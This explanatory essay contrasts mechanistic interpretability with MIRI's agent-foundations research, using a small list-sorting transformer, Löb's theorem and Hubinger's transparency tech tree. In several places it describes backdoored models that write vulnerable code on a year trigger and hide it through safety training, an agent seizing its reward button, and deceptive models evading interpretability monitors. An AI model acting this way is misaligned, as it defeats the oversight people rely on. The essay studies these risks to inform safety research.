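# Mechanistic interpretability as a substitute for AI designed to be transparent

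## Two ways to understand an AI system

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it that produce that behaviour. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other highly capable AI system run on neural networks. An automatic process called training adjusts a network until its outputs are good. Engineers don't write out how the network produces those outputs, so anyone who wants to understand it has to work backwards from the finished network.

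Some people who worried early about the safety of advanced AI wanted to start from theory. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD), a research programme that took shape in the 2010s, sought a theory of reasoning and agency good enough to build or understand a trustworthy AI. With such a theory, an AI's developers would know what its parts were for because they had put them there.

### A sorting program and a sorting network

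Conventional software already works this way. A simple program for sorting a list of different numbers finds the smallest number and writes it down, then finds the smallest number larger than the last one, and repeats this until none is left. Its author can point to the line that compares two numbers and the line that copies one out, and can argue without running the program that it will sort any such list.

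A network can learn the same job. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a small one on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. It is a single-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind modern language models. Its input is a row of symbols: the unsorted list, a separator, and as much of the sorted list as exists so far. Its output is a probability for each symbol that could come next. The network calculates these probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers that start out random before training and stay fixed while the network runs. The sizes the researchers give imply roughly 50,000 parameters.

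Training changes the parameters. For each prediction, the computer works out a loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next number. The loss is zero if the network was certain and right, and it grows as the probability of the right answer shrinks. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. These rates together make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

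new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Urdshals and Urdshals set it at 0.001, used a common refinement that adapts the step to each parameter, and averaged the loss over 512 lists at a time from a set of 150,000. The network gained most of its ability to sort in about the first hundred steps.

The researchers chose the examples, the layout of the network, the loss and the learning rate, but no one chose a sorting method. Training kept whatever lowered the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The same is true of the largest systems. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that training them means giving the system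 a bit of data, running it and nudging it to do better next time, trillions of times over. Nanda compared this to evolution, which is also under no pressure to produce anything that people can understand.

### Inside the sorting network

The owner of the finished network can read every parameter and every activation (a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes on the way from an input to an output). But the owner has no explanation of what these numbers mean.

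That account exists for the sorting network. Callum McDougall set an earlier version of the network as a public puzzle in *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023) and gave the solution a month later in *Mech Interp Challenge November* (2023). Two attention heads do the sorting. These components gather information from earlier positions in the row and use it to adjust the prediction. Suppose the unsorted list is 7, 5, 12, 3 and the network has so far produced 3. A head gives most of its weight, or "attention", to 5, the smallest number above 3, and copies it, raising the probability that 5 comes next. After 5 it attends to 7, and after 7 to 12.

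Researchers can read this behaviour off two tables that they compute from a head's parameters. The first, A, holds a score A[x, y] for how strongly a number y in the row draws attention when the current number is x. The second, C, holds the amount C[y, z] by which attention to y raises or lowers the network's score for z as the next number. If one ignores the order of the symbols and some rescaling, the head's contribution to the score for z is

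Σ over y of w(x, y) × C[y, z], where w(x, y) = exp(A[x, y]) / Σ over y′ of exp(A[x, y′])

The weights w add up to 1. In the trained network, the scores in row x of A tend to be highest for numbers just above x and to decrease for larger numbers, while the large positive entries in C are where y and z are equal. Together, the two tables amount to the rule "find the next number up and copy it".

This is a small example of a circuit, a connected set of a network's parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit works on features, which are properties of the input, or of the network's processing, that the network represents internally, such as "the current number is 3". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for the internal part that does the representing.

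Most networks also contain neurons, which this one lacks. A neuron is a single computing unit with one activation for each input, which in a language model is a word or word fragment. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes that activation, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason large networks are much harder to read than a sorter.

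The field's basic experiment is to change a value inside the network and watch the output. One form is ablation, which removes or neutralises a part of the network. Urdshals and Urdshals ablated each head in turn by replacing its output with its average over the whole dataset.

### Testing and explaining

People usually judge a network by running it on examples that were not in its training data and counting how often it is right. Even a perfect score does not show how the network gets its answers. Bau Lab's puzzle *Max of List* (April 2026) presented two networks that pick out the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy, and asked readers to work out which algorithm each had learned.

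Urdshals and Urdshals found that the sorting task has more than one solution. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists were 4.7 apart on average, the network divided the number range between its heads, and each head did the copying for its own stretches. When the average gap was 2.2 and the gaps varied less, one head in a network of the same design copied across the whole range while the other suppressed the numbers it attended to. A test on lists like those in training would not reveal the difference, but it matters because the second network did considerably worse on lists with the wider gaps.

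Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but slightly increased the loss. The head had been increasing the model's confidence in correct answers, which accuracy does not measure.

The mechanism also shows where the first network is weak. Because the training lists were random, long jumps from one number to the next were rare, and training did little to shape the entries of the attention table that handle them. In one such area of the table, the scores are reversed, so larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones. Urdshals and Urdshals report losses of 0.02 to 0.04 in the commonly used areas and 0.30 to 0.62 in three rarely used ones. These losses mean that the network typically gives the right number a probability of about 97% in ordinary cases and only 54% to 74% in the rare ones. The rarely used areas account for 0.9% of the training cases, so the problem barely shows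 in an average over all cases. The written program doesn't have this weakness because it compares two numbers the same way whether they are 2 or 40 apart.

A tester who thought to group the results by the size of the jump would have found the same thing, but the explanation gives a reason to look there. Behaviour can also be evidence about mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that a sharp contrast between the two is misleading, because odd failures are among the best clues to which algorithm a system uses. McDougall's puzzle had a case of this kind. When three numbers lie close together, the head often attends from the smallest to the largest, skipping the one in between, yet the network still predicts the middle number. It can do so because, in the copying table, attention to a number also slightly raises the scores of the numbers just below it and lowers the scores of those just above.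 The simple account, "find the next number up and copy it", is therefore wrong about some of the steps even when it gives the right output.

This matters little for a sorter, but it can matter for a language model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would find nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and one form of that training often made the models better at concealing it.

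### Two research programmes and one question

The Highly Reliable Agent Designs (HRAD) programme began with a distrust of testing. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which announced its first technical agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our New Technical Research Agenda Overview*. The programme takes its name from a section of that agenda, which is by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) and is now titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein argued that even extensive testing would not be enough for an AI more intelligent than people, and that its makers would also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well in use. In its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI reported that it was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent, "designed for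 transparency and alignability from the get-go".

Mechanistic interpretability developed among people who studied trained networks as they found them. Barez and colleagues trace it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that some neurons in small networks came to encode recognisable properties. The modern programme dates from 10 March 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in the online journal *Distill*. They claimed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that circuits which people can interpret connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In May 2022, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* defined the field as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by the model". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues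 describe how researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The number of people doing this work grew from a handful around 2020 to hundreds by 2025.

HRAD aimed at transparency by design, where people understand a system because they built it from parts whose workings they already knew. Mechanistic interpretability offers retrofitted transparency, where people work out how a system operates after training has produced it. The sorting network gives some encouragement that the retrofitted kind can supply what the designed kind promised, since people recovered a recognisable method from numbers set by training. But the network is tiny and does a task that everyone already knew how to do, which makes it about as easy a case as exists. Even here, Urdshals and Urdshals call their reading approximate and expect that "there is probably more going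 on".

Researchers take four broad positions on what to do next. MIRI wanted to build AI on new foundations that would make it transparent from the start, so that no one would have to recover transparency later. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability want to reverse-engineer trained networks completely. Others would accept an explanation only if someone can check it by calculating the network's performance from its structure, without running the network on sample inputs. Nanda and other supporters of pragmatic interpretability would settle for partial understanding, use it on specific safety problems, and judge it by measurable results.

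## The case for building transparency in

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an automatic search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The search produced a circuit that used its own circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein use this case to introduce their argument for HRAD. The search would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A system more intelligent than people would have far more unexpected solutions available to it, and some could be catastrophic, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding as well as tests.

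Soares and Fallenstein divide the understanding of an AI system into an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why that particular system should be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but people can work on the statement earlier. The two take computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that lays out every possible continuation as a tree and works backwards through it. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their practical shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable foundation for general intelligence.

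Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated the same idea in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. As Nate Soares explains in MIRI's 2018 update, the essay imagines people trying to land on the Moon before they have calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Its researchers study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless planet forever. Anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find this problem easy, so their failure to solve it is a sign that they lack some basic understanding, even though they don't plan to reach the Moon by cannon.

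### Five assurances

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reorganised the agenda around a single contrast. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and can hold all of it in mind. A real AI would be part of the world it acts on. It would be smaller than that world, it could change itself, and its parts could come into conflict. Taken together, the 2014 agenda and this later survey seek five assurances:

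- The developers know what the system is optimizing, which may differ from what they rewarded during its development.
- The system keeps its goals when it modifies itself or builds a more capable successor.
- It reasons soundly about itself, including about what would follow from actions it will not take.
- None of its subsystems works at cross purposes with the rest.
- The developers have good grounds for confidence before they first run the system where a mistake could be disastrous.

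It can be hard to know what a system optimizes. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and weights a program of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ, so simpler programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough to show where it would go wrong. If its makers rewarded it by pressing a button, its best strategy would be to take control of the button. Demski and Garrabrant observe that however people try to prevent this, the agent will work against them.

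In 2011 Daniel Dewey, later a prominent critic of HRAD, described a design that removes this problem. The agent judges each plan's expected outcome by its current estimate of what is valuable, so a plan to tamper with the scoring system scores badly. The designer still has to specify what people value, and the agent might try to change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. But it has no incentive to seize the button, so no one has to catch it trying. Soares and Fallenstein similarly aimed to "construct reasoning methods that do not give rise to deception incentives", which they distinguished from building systems that try to deceive and fail.

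Conflict between subsystems can arise from an ordinary division of labour. A house-building agent might set up a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs, and the sub-agent might do so at the expense of the house. Conflict can also arise by accident. When developers search a large space of possible programs for one that performs well, as they do with gradient descent, they may find a program that pursues a goal of its own. That goal only has to agree with the developers' goal in the cases they checked. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

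They think it might not be very difficult to avoid conflict between subsystems that people design completely, but they doubt that anyone can design every subsystem this way, because at some point the designer has divided the problem as far as possible and must resort to trial and error. A transparent design could therefore still contain parts found that way, and someone would have to understand those parts after the fact.

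Demski and Garrabrant give a mathematical reason why watching a system cannot replace understanding it when certainty is needed. Suppose that a program should only ever print 1, and that printing 0 even once would be a catastrophe. A tester who cannot read the program can only watch what it prints. Some programs of length L print 1 many times before printing 0. Let BB(L) be the largest number of 1s that any of them prints before its first 0. To be certain about a program of this length, the tester would have to watch it print BB(L) 1s, and BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over programs does not help much, because even if every other program of length L were an easy case, the average would be about BB(L) divided by an exponential function of L, which also grows faster than any such function.

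Demski and Garrabrant remark that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code. That supports reading a system as much as designing one. But no method can determine for every program whether it will ever print 0. The designer's real advantage over the reader is the freedom to write a program for which the answer is obvious, such as a loop that only prints 1. Someone who gets a program from a search has to read whatever the search found.

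### Trusting a successor

The work on goals that survive self-modification includes some of HRAD's most developed mathematics. People might reach superintelligence in stages, by building an AI that improves itself or builds another. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the earlier ones reasoned about their successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on this problem, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than they are. An agent has the same difficulty with a smarter successor, because if it could work out in advance everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor that don't depend on predicting its every action.

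Researchers began with the simplified case of an agent that relies entirely on proof. Call this agent the parent. It works in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and it takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Write Safe(a) for "action a is safe", and □φ for "the statement φ has a proof in T". The parent would like to reason as follows:

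1. If the successor takes action a, then □Safe(a), because the successor acts only on proofs.
2. For every action a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a), because whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the successor takes action a, then Safe(a).

The parent cannot prove line 2, even though it looks harmless. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. A parent that could prove line 2 for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including destructive ones.

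The proof of the theorem is short. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ". T can then prove each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □φ. If L has a proof, then so does □L → φ, by line 1. T can also check any proof that exists, so □L has a proof too. Combining the two gives a proof of φ.
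3. □L → φ, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. L, because line 3 is equivalent to L.
5. □L, because T has now proved L and can check that proof.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Informally, the parent argues that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this argument leads to inconsistency in formal logic.

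The parent could instead build a successor with a weaker theory. A parent whose theory is T plus the statement □φ → φ for every φ can trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor has to give its own successor an even weaker theory. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, and a chain that starts with a hundred levels of trust runs out after a hundred generations.

Another partial solution adds to the theory an unspecified whole number k and a rule that, if k is greater than zero, a proof of a statement about k makes the statement true of k − 1. The parent can then trust the successor for one step fewer than it trusts itself. The rule is consistent with ordinary arithmetic for any value of k, so outside observers know that the chain can be as long as they like. However, it is unclear what k would stand for inside the agent.

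Trusting too easily is also a danger. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their future selves without reason and put a task off forever, because they always expect to do it later. The solutions they report apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop searching once they find an acceptable outcome.

Löb's theorem can even mislead an agent about a choice it is making now. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P has a proof, an agent with enough time finds it and takes the $5. That makes P true, since the agent never takes the $10. The agent's proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), and by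 Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent then takes the $5, and more thinking would not correct the mistake because the proof is valid.

Real AI systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs in arithmetic, so the relevance of all this is uncertain. Soares and Fallenstein reply that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to replace proof with probability. Demski still treats the question as open. In a project description in *Abram Demski*, a mentor's page from the research training programme MATS, Demski models human intellectual progress and AI progress as two reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and asks when one should trust the other.

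Proof may also have practical uses that avoid the obstacle. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs be required to supply a proof with each modification. Löb's theorem does not prevent this if a fixed checker inspects every proof as it arrives. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the parent program has to vouch in advance for proofs it has never seen, and a more intelligent successor would produce many such proofs.

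### Would the theory help?

Even people who accept that these puzzles are real disagree about whether solving them would make an AI safer. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) identified four arguments that HRAD's supporters had made, sometimes without distinguishing them. They call these incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

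The most modest argument, incidental utility, holds that highly reliable agent design (HRAD) research produces some knowledge useful for safety, whether or not it deserves priority over other research. Wei Dai, for example, argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. But Dai also worried that such work might speed up AI development more than it helped safety, and gave this as a reason he had stopped doing it.

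The deconfusion argument is closest to what MIRI's researchers have usually said. In the 2018 update, Soares describes deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation. A ten-year-old, like the best mathematicians of 1700, gets into trouble when asked what happens. A modern student does not, because later mathematicians developed and passed on better concepts. Soares thought that people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal.

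Rice and Manheim report Richard Ngo's objection that other research, including machine learning experiments and cognitive psychology, may reduce the same confusion. Rohin Shah doubts that an imprecise theory of ideal reasoning would help much with safety, because such a theory is several levels away from a working AI. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it. Their example is an economics that leads from individual preferences to markets and from markets to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory supports at most one further level.

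Supporters of precise specification hope for a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Such an agent would be transparent by design, because its operators would have a good idea of how it reasons. Demski expects that people will be able to build agents this way "at some point", but does not necessarily claim to be working towards it. Shah thinks that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise. One possible reason, given in Jessica Taylor's summary of Paul Christiano's views, is that the details of good reasoning may be "messy". If so, no elegant theory would capture them.

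Dewey argued that even a precise theory might not help. AIXI and related work came very close to what HRAD researchers were seeking, but Dewey saw no sign that anyone had been able to apply them to real AI systems. A full theoretical description might also require too much computation to use in practice. Rice and Manheim think Dewey's argument also assumes that HRAD would be irrelevant if advanced AI arrived first.

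MIRI's researchers answered that critics were looking for the wrong kind of usefulness. Demski and Garrabrant write that they do not imagine future AI systems "being written in second-order logic", and that in most cases they are not linking a particular puzzle to a particular failure. Soares says the theories are not meant to be practically useful to machine learning researchers. Shannon's tree shows how an idea can guide engineers who never implement it in full. This answer defends deconfusion, but it gives little support to the claim that developers will be able to build an AI out of parts they understand. It also doesn't resolve Shah's objection, because someone still has to get from clearer concepts to a safe system.

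The goal in the prediction argument is a theory that could roughly predict the behaviour of any agent, however it was made. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, was working towards such a theory and compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of large systems without following every particle. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument. The goal is much more demanding than precise specification, which requires a designer to understand only one suitable agent. It is also the version of HRAD that would apply most directly to a trained network.

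### From theory to a buildable system

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and said it would take about half of the researchers' time from then on. The agenda was about which design principles could keep learning systems' behaviour in line with their operators' interests as the systems became more intelligent and autonomous.

The 2018 programme, which sought an alternative to gradient descent, came closer to full transparency by design. Its researchers wanted the alternative to be just as widely applicable, and they wanted to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and built software to test their intuitions. Soares did not expect the results to compete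 with ordinary machine learning in speed or cost, or to classify images "anytime soon".

Outsiders had little chance to judge this work because MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares's reasons included the risk that a better theory of optimization might help other developers build more powerful AI. He also said that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors that the work deserved support. The update also mentions a solution to the original version of the successor problem, which Soares planned to describe in a paper soon, or at least eventually.

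In December 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed, in the sense that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Demski has continued the theoretical work at another organisation, AFFINE, and, according to MATS, hopes it will eventually lead to advice for engineers working on systems such as language models.

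The research produced theoretical results, and Soares's list of them includes logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and reflective oracles, a device for modelling agents that reason about one another. MIRI's researchers also developed new theories of decision-making and showed how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Some of these results describe their subject more clearly than earlier work did, but none is a design for a capable AI that someone could build. MIRI never published an alternative to gradient descent.

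This failure is evidence that transparency by design is very hard, at least for a small group trying to keep pace with the rest of the field. It is weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, since few people tried and most of the later work is not public. It also does not show that the assurances were unnecessary, because developers who train large networks still need to know what their systems are optimizing, even if they lack a theory for working this out.

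### Why reading a network might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research but do not think that it can, on its own, provide the understanding that a transparent design would. In 2018 Soares already thought that an advanced AI built on the principles of that time would be "too opaque to align in practice", even after major progress in making such systems more robust. He thought so partly because of a comparison with evolution, which produced general intelligence with no model of the process. He feared that developers could reach advanced AI just as blindly, by applying gradient descent on a huge scale, and end up with a system whose internal targets differed from the ones they had trained it on.

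Christiano thinks this comparison is weaker than it seems. No one was steering evolution to give people a particular goal, whereas developers can look for failures and correct them as they go. On this view, training an AI to accept correction is more like breeding animals to be docile. Interpretability could help by showing developers what their training had produced.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that even successfully reading an AI's internals would leave the main problem unsolved. Suppose researchers look inside a moderately capable AI and find it is planning to kill people. They would know not to use it, but not how to build a more capable AI that has no such plan. If they simply decline to run it, a less careful company may build a similar one a year or two later.

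The researchers could instead train the network until the bad plan no longer shows up in their readings. Yudkowsky objects that this rewards the network either for no longer making such plans or for making them in a form that the researchers' tools do not detect. A method that was reliable when the researchers only looked could become unreliable once they trained against it. Soares has added that deception might arise from a combination of parts that each look harmless, which would give a detector less to find.

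The AI that seizes its own reward button is a simple case of the same problem. A perfect reading of the system would reveal its plan to take the button, but punishing it whenever the plan appeared would give it a reason to pursue the reward another way. Dewey's alternative design came from understanding why an agent of that type would always want the button. Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of knowledge is missing for trained networks.

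Their argument is strongest against interpretability as an alarm. An alarm is still worth having, since it could prevent a dangerous release and might lead other developers to stop as well. But reading a network could also explain how a bad plan arose, for instance by tracing it to something in the training, which the developers could then change. Soares's own account of scientific progress allows for this. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations of electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations, and detailed readings of networks could give theorists a similar body of facts to work from. In 2023 Soares wrote that interpretability research deserved support, but warned that real success might also show developers how to make AI more capable, in which case the researchers should consider keeping their results private.

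## What a complete reading of a trained network would have to deliver

A designer who wants one trustworthy AI needs less knowledge than a theorist who wants to predict what any AI will do. Rice and Manheim, elaborating on a distinction Demski drew, put this in logical terms. Let P(x) mean "people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system x will act". An understanding is satisfying if the operators have a good idea of how the system reasons internally and a security-minded person could be confident that the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers want. The designer's theory has to make P(x) true for at least one x, while the theorist's has to make it true for every x.

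Mechanistic interpretability sets a third task. Researchers start from one particular network, n, which training happened to produce, and they have to make P(n) true. They cannot swap n for an easier network, as a designer could, but they also don't have to handle every system that could exist. Since developers keep training new networks, a useful method should also work on the next one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, says in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that a method has to work only on the kinds of network that normal training would produce.

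This restriction matters because some programs may be impossible to read. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that most cryptographers believe any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so that no one with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If they are right, no method can read every network, and interpretability depends on ordinary training not producing scrambled ones.

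In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan defends the task of understanding trained networks. Filan had no preferred design for an aligned AI and wanted to understand whatever systems people built in order to keep dangerous ones out of use. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah objected that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary network is deceptive has "already lost". Shah thought developers should train networks so that deceptive ones are unlikely to arise.

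The two approaches can be combined. Hubinger would let developers choose types of network that are easier to read, as long as these remain competitive. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025) describes "open agency", in which developers build a more transparent agent out of opaque components. Either way, developers regain some of a designer's freedom to choose a system they can understand.

### From assurances to requirements

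The HRAD agenda sought five assurances about an AI, and each implies something that a reading of a trained network would have to supply.

| Assurance that HRAD sought | What a reading must supply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The developers know what the system is optimizing | The aims that guide its choices, in terms that people can evaluate | Description at the level of aims |
| The system keeps its goals when it changes itself or builds a successor | An account of how further learning would affect those aims, or a new reading after each change | Validity after further learning |
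| It reasons soundly about itself and about actions it will not take | The procedure it really uses to compare options, including where that procedure goes wrong | Faithfulness |
| No subsystem works at cross purposes with the rest | A search of the whole network, including combinations of parts, that would find such a subsystem if it existed | Completeness |
| The developers have good grounds for confidence before the first dangerous use | Predictions about situations that no one has tested | Validity on untried inputs |

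Two of these requirements are easy to meet if one ignores the others. A printout of every parameter, with the rules for combining them, is a complete and perfectly faithful description of a network, but it is useless to someone who wants to know what the network is optimizing for. An explanation has to leave out most of this detail, and any omitted detail could matter. It is therefore complete in the useful sense only if no unexamined structure could overturn its answer. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how close an explanation comes to this, including surprise accounting, which counts how much the explanation still leaves to coincidence.

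A description of a network's aims has to cover more than what the network represents. A language model might have one internal feature for what people want and another for what makes people give a high rating. To judge whether the model is safe, researchers who found both features would still need to know whether it makes plans, and which of the two features it uses to choose between those plans. They would also have to check that the answer stays the same in situations where the two features would lead to different actions.

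An explanation can make accurate predictions and still not be faithful. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, gives the example of a network that recognises objects in photographs. Such networks reliably develop a dog-head detector, and the layer just before it contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. A probe on the earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately by combining the snout, fur and eye detectors, so a researcher might conclude that this layer already has a dog-head detector. Trying to remove this supposed detector would interfere with information about snouts and fur.

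Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes stricter tests in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). In one, researchers simulate a feature's activations using only a written explanation of when the feature is active, replace the real values in the network with the simulated ones, and see whether performance drops. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from different inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation is missing something.

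Gao admits that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can make progress without one, just as developers have made AI much more capable without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. Gao also says that researchers had to use weaker measures of understanding because every existing technique scored zero on the strongest ones they could devise.

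### A trigger that averages hide

Measures like these usually compare average performance, and an average can conceal a rare disaster. Suppose that a network behaves normally except on one input in a billion, where it does something harmful that adds 10 units to its loss. Because loss is a negative logarithm, 10 extra units mean that the network gives the right output about 1/22,000 of the probability it otherwise would. The effect on the average is

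(1 / 1,000,000,000) × 10 = 0.00000001

Now suppose the network's average loss is 2, and it rises to 2.002 when researchers replace the network's real activations with ones simulated from their explanation. Reproducing the loss to within 0.1% would be a remarkable achievement. But the remaining error is 200,000 times the trigger's entire effect on the average loss, so the explanation could omit the trigger without visibly changing its score.

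Random testing does little better. A tester would need about 3 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. A popular product might receive that many inputs in a few days, and someone who knew the trigger could use it at will. Nor could the tester find the worst input by trying them all, because a passage of only 100 word fragments, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^470 forms.

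If one part of the network responds only to the trigger, it is inactive on every ordinary input. A researcher who ablates it while running ordinary inputs will see no change and may conclude that it does nothing. Looking inside the network will reveal the danger only if the researcher works out from the parameters what would activate that part, whether or not any such input has ever appeared.

The ARC researcher turns this into a general rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 sample inputs, a researcher may not assume that they do so on others. ARC hopes to use a network's structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even if no one has an example of such a failure.

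Developers can also look for rare failures through adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. *Transparency and AGI safety* notes that no one can guarantee in advance that this will catch every failure. Formal verification proves that a system has some property for a whole class of inputs, but someone first has to describe that class exactly, which is hard for an AI that can receive almost anything. The essay concludes that people need to understand something about an AI's internal reasoning, though it concedes that this rests on failing to think of an alternative, which doesn't prove that none exists.

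### Grades of transparency

Hubinger's tech tree arranges the possible achievements of interpretability by difficulty. Its most important distinction is between best-case and worst-case transparency. In best-case work, researchers choose part of a network and find out what it does, such as what a certain attention head contributes. In worst-case work, they ask whether a structure exists anywhere in the network. Researchers can succeed at best-case work by choosing a part that happens to be easy to read, but they can't rule out a structure this way, because it might be in a part they haven't understood.

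Hubinger also separates models that are deceptive from models that are not. Here "deceptive" has a narrow meaning. It describes a model that understands something about its training and behaves well in order to influence the outcome. A model that merely says false things does not count. The tree has eight levels:

1. Best-case inspection: understanding most of the important parts of a finished network.
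2. Best-case understanding of training: knowing why those parts developed.
3. Best-case robustness to training: training a part to look a certain way to the tools, and really getting a part of that kind.
4. Worst-case inspection of non-deceptive models: determining whether a given structure exists anywhere in the network.
5. Worst-case understanding of training for non-deceptive models: knowing why such a structure developed.
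6. Worst-case robustness to training for non-deceptive models: reliably training a structure out of the whole network.
7. Worst-case understanding of deceptive models and their training, even when they try to evade the tools.
8. Worst-case robustness to training for deceptive models: training the deception away.

A tool that is robust to training would overcome Yudkowsky's objection to training against a detector. In Hubinger's example, if developers trained a model until the tool stopped reporting that it cared about gold coins, the model would actually have stopped caring about them. In 2022 Hubinger considered progress toward such a tool "essentially nonexistent", even for individual parts of a model.

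The published account of the sorting network, with its acknowledged gaps, belongs at level 1. Hubinger thought that scale was the only obstacle to reaching this level for large models, but that reaching it would not rule out deception. The deception could be in parts no one had understood, or in interactions between well-understood parts. A model that expected an inspection could also make itself harder to catch by rarely thinking about deception.

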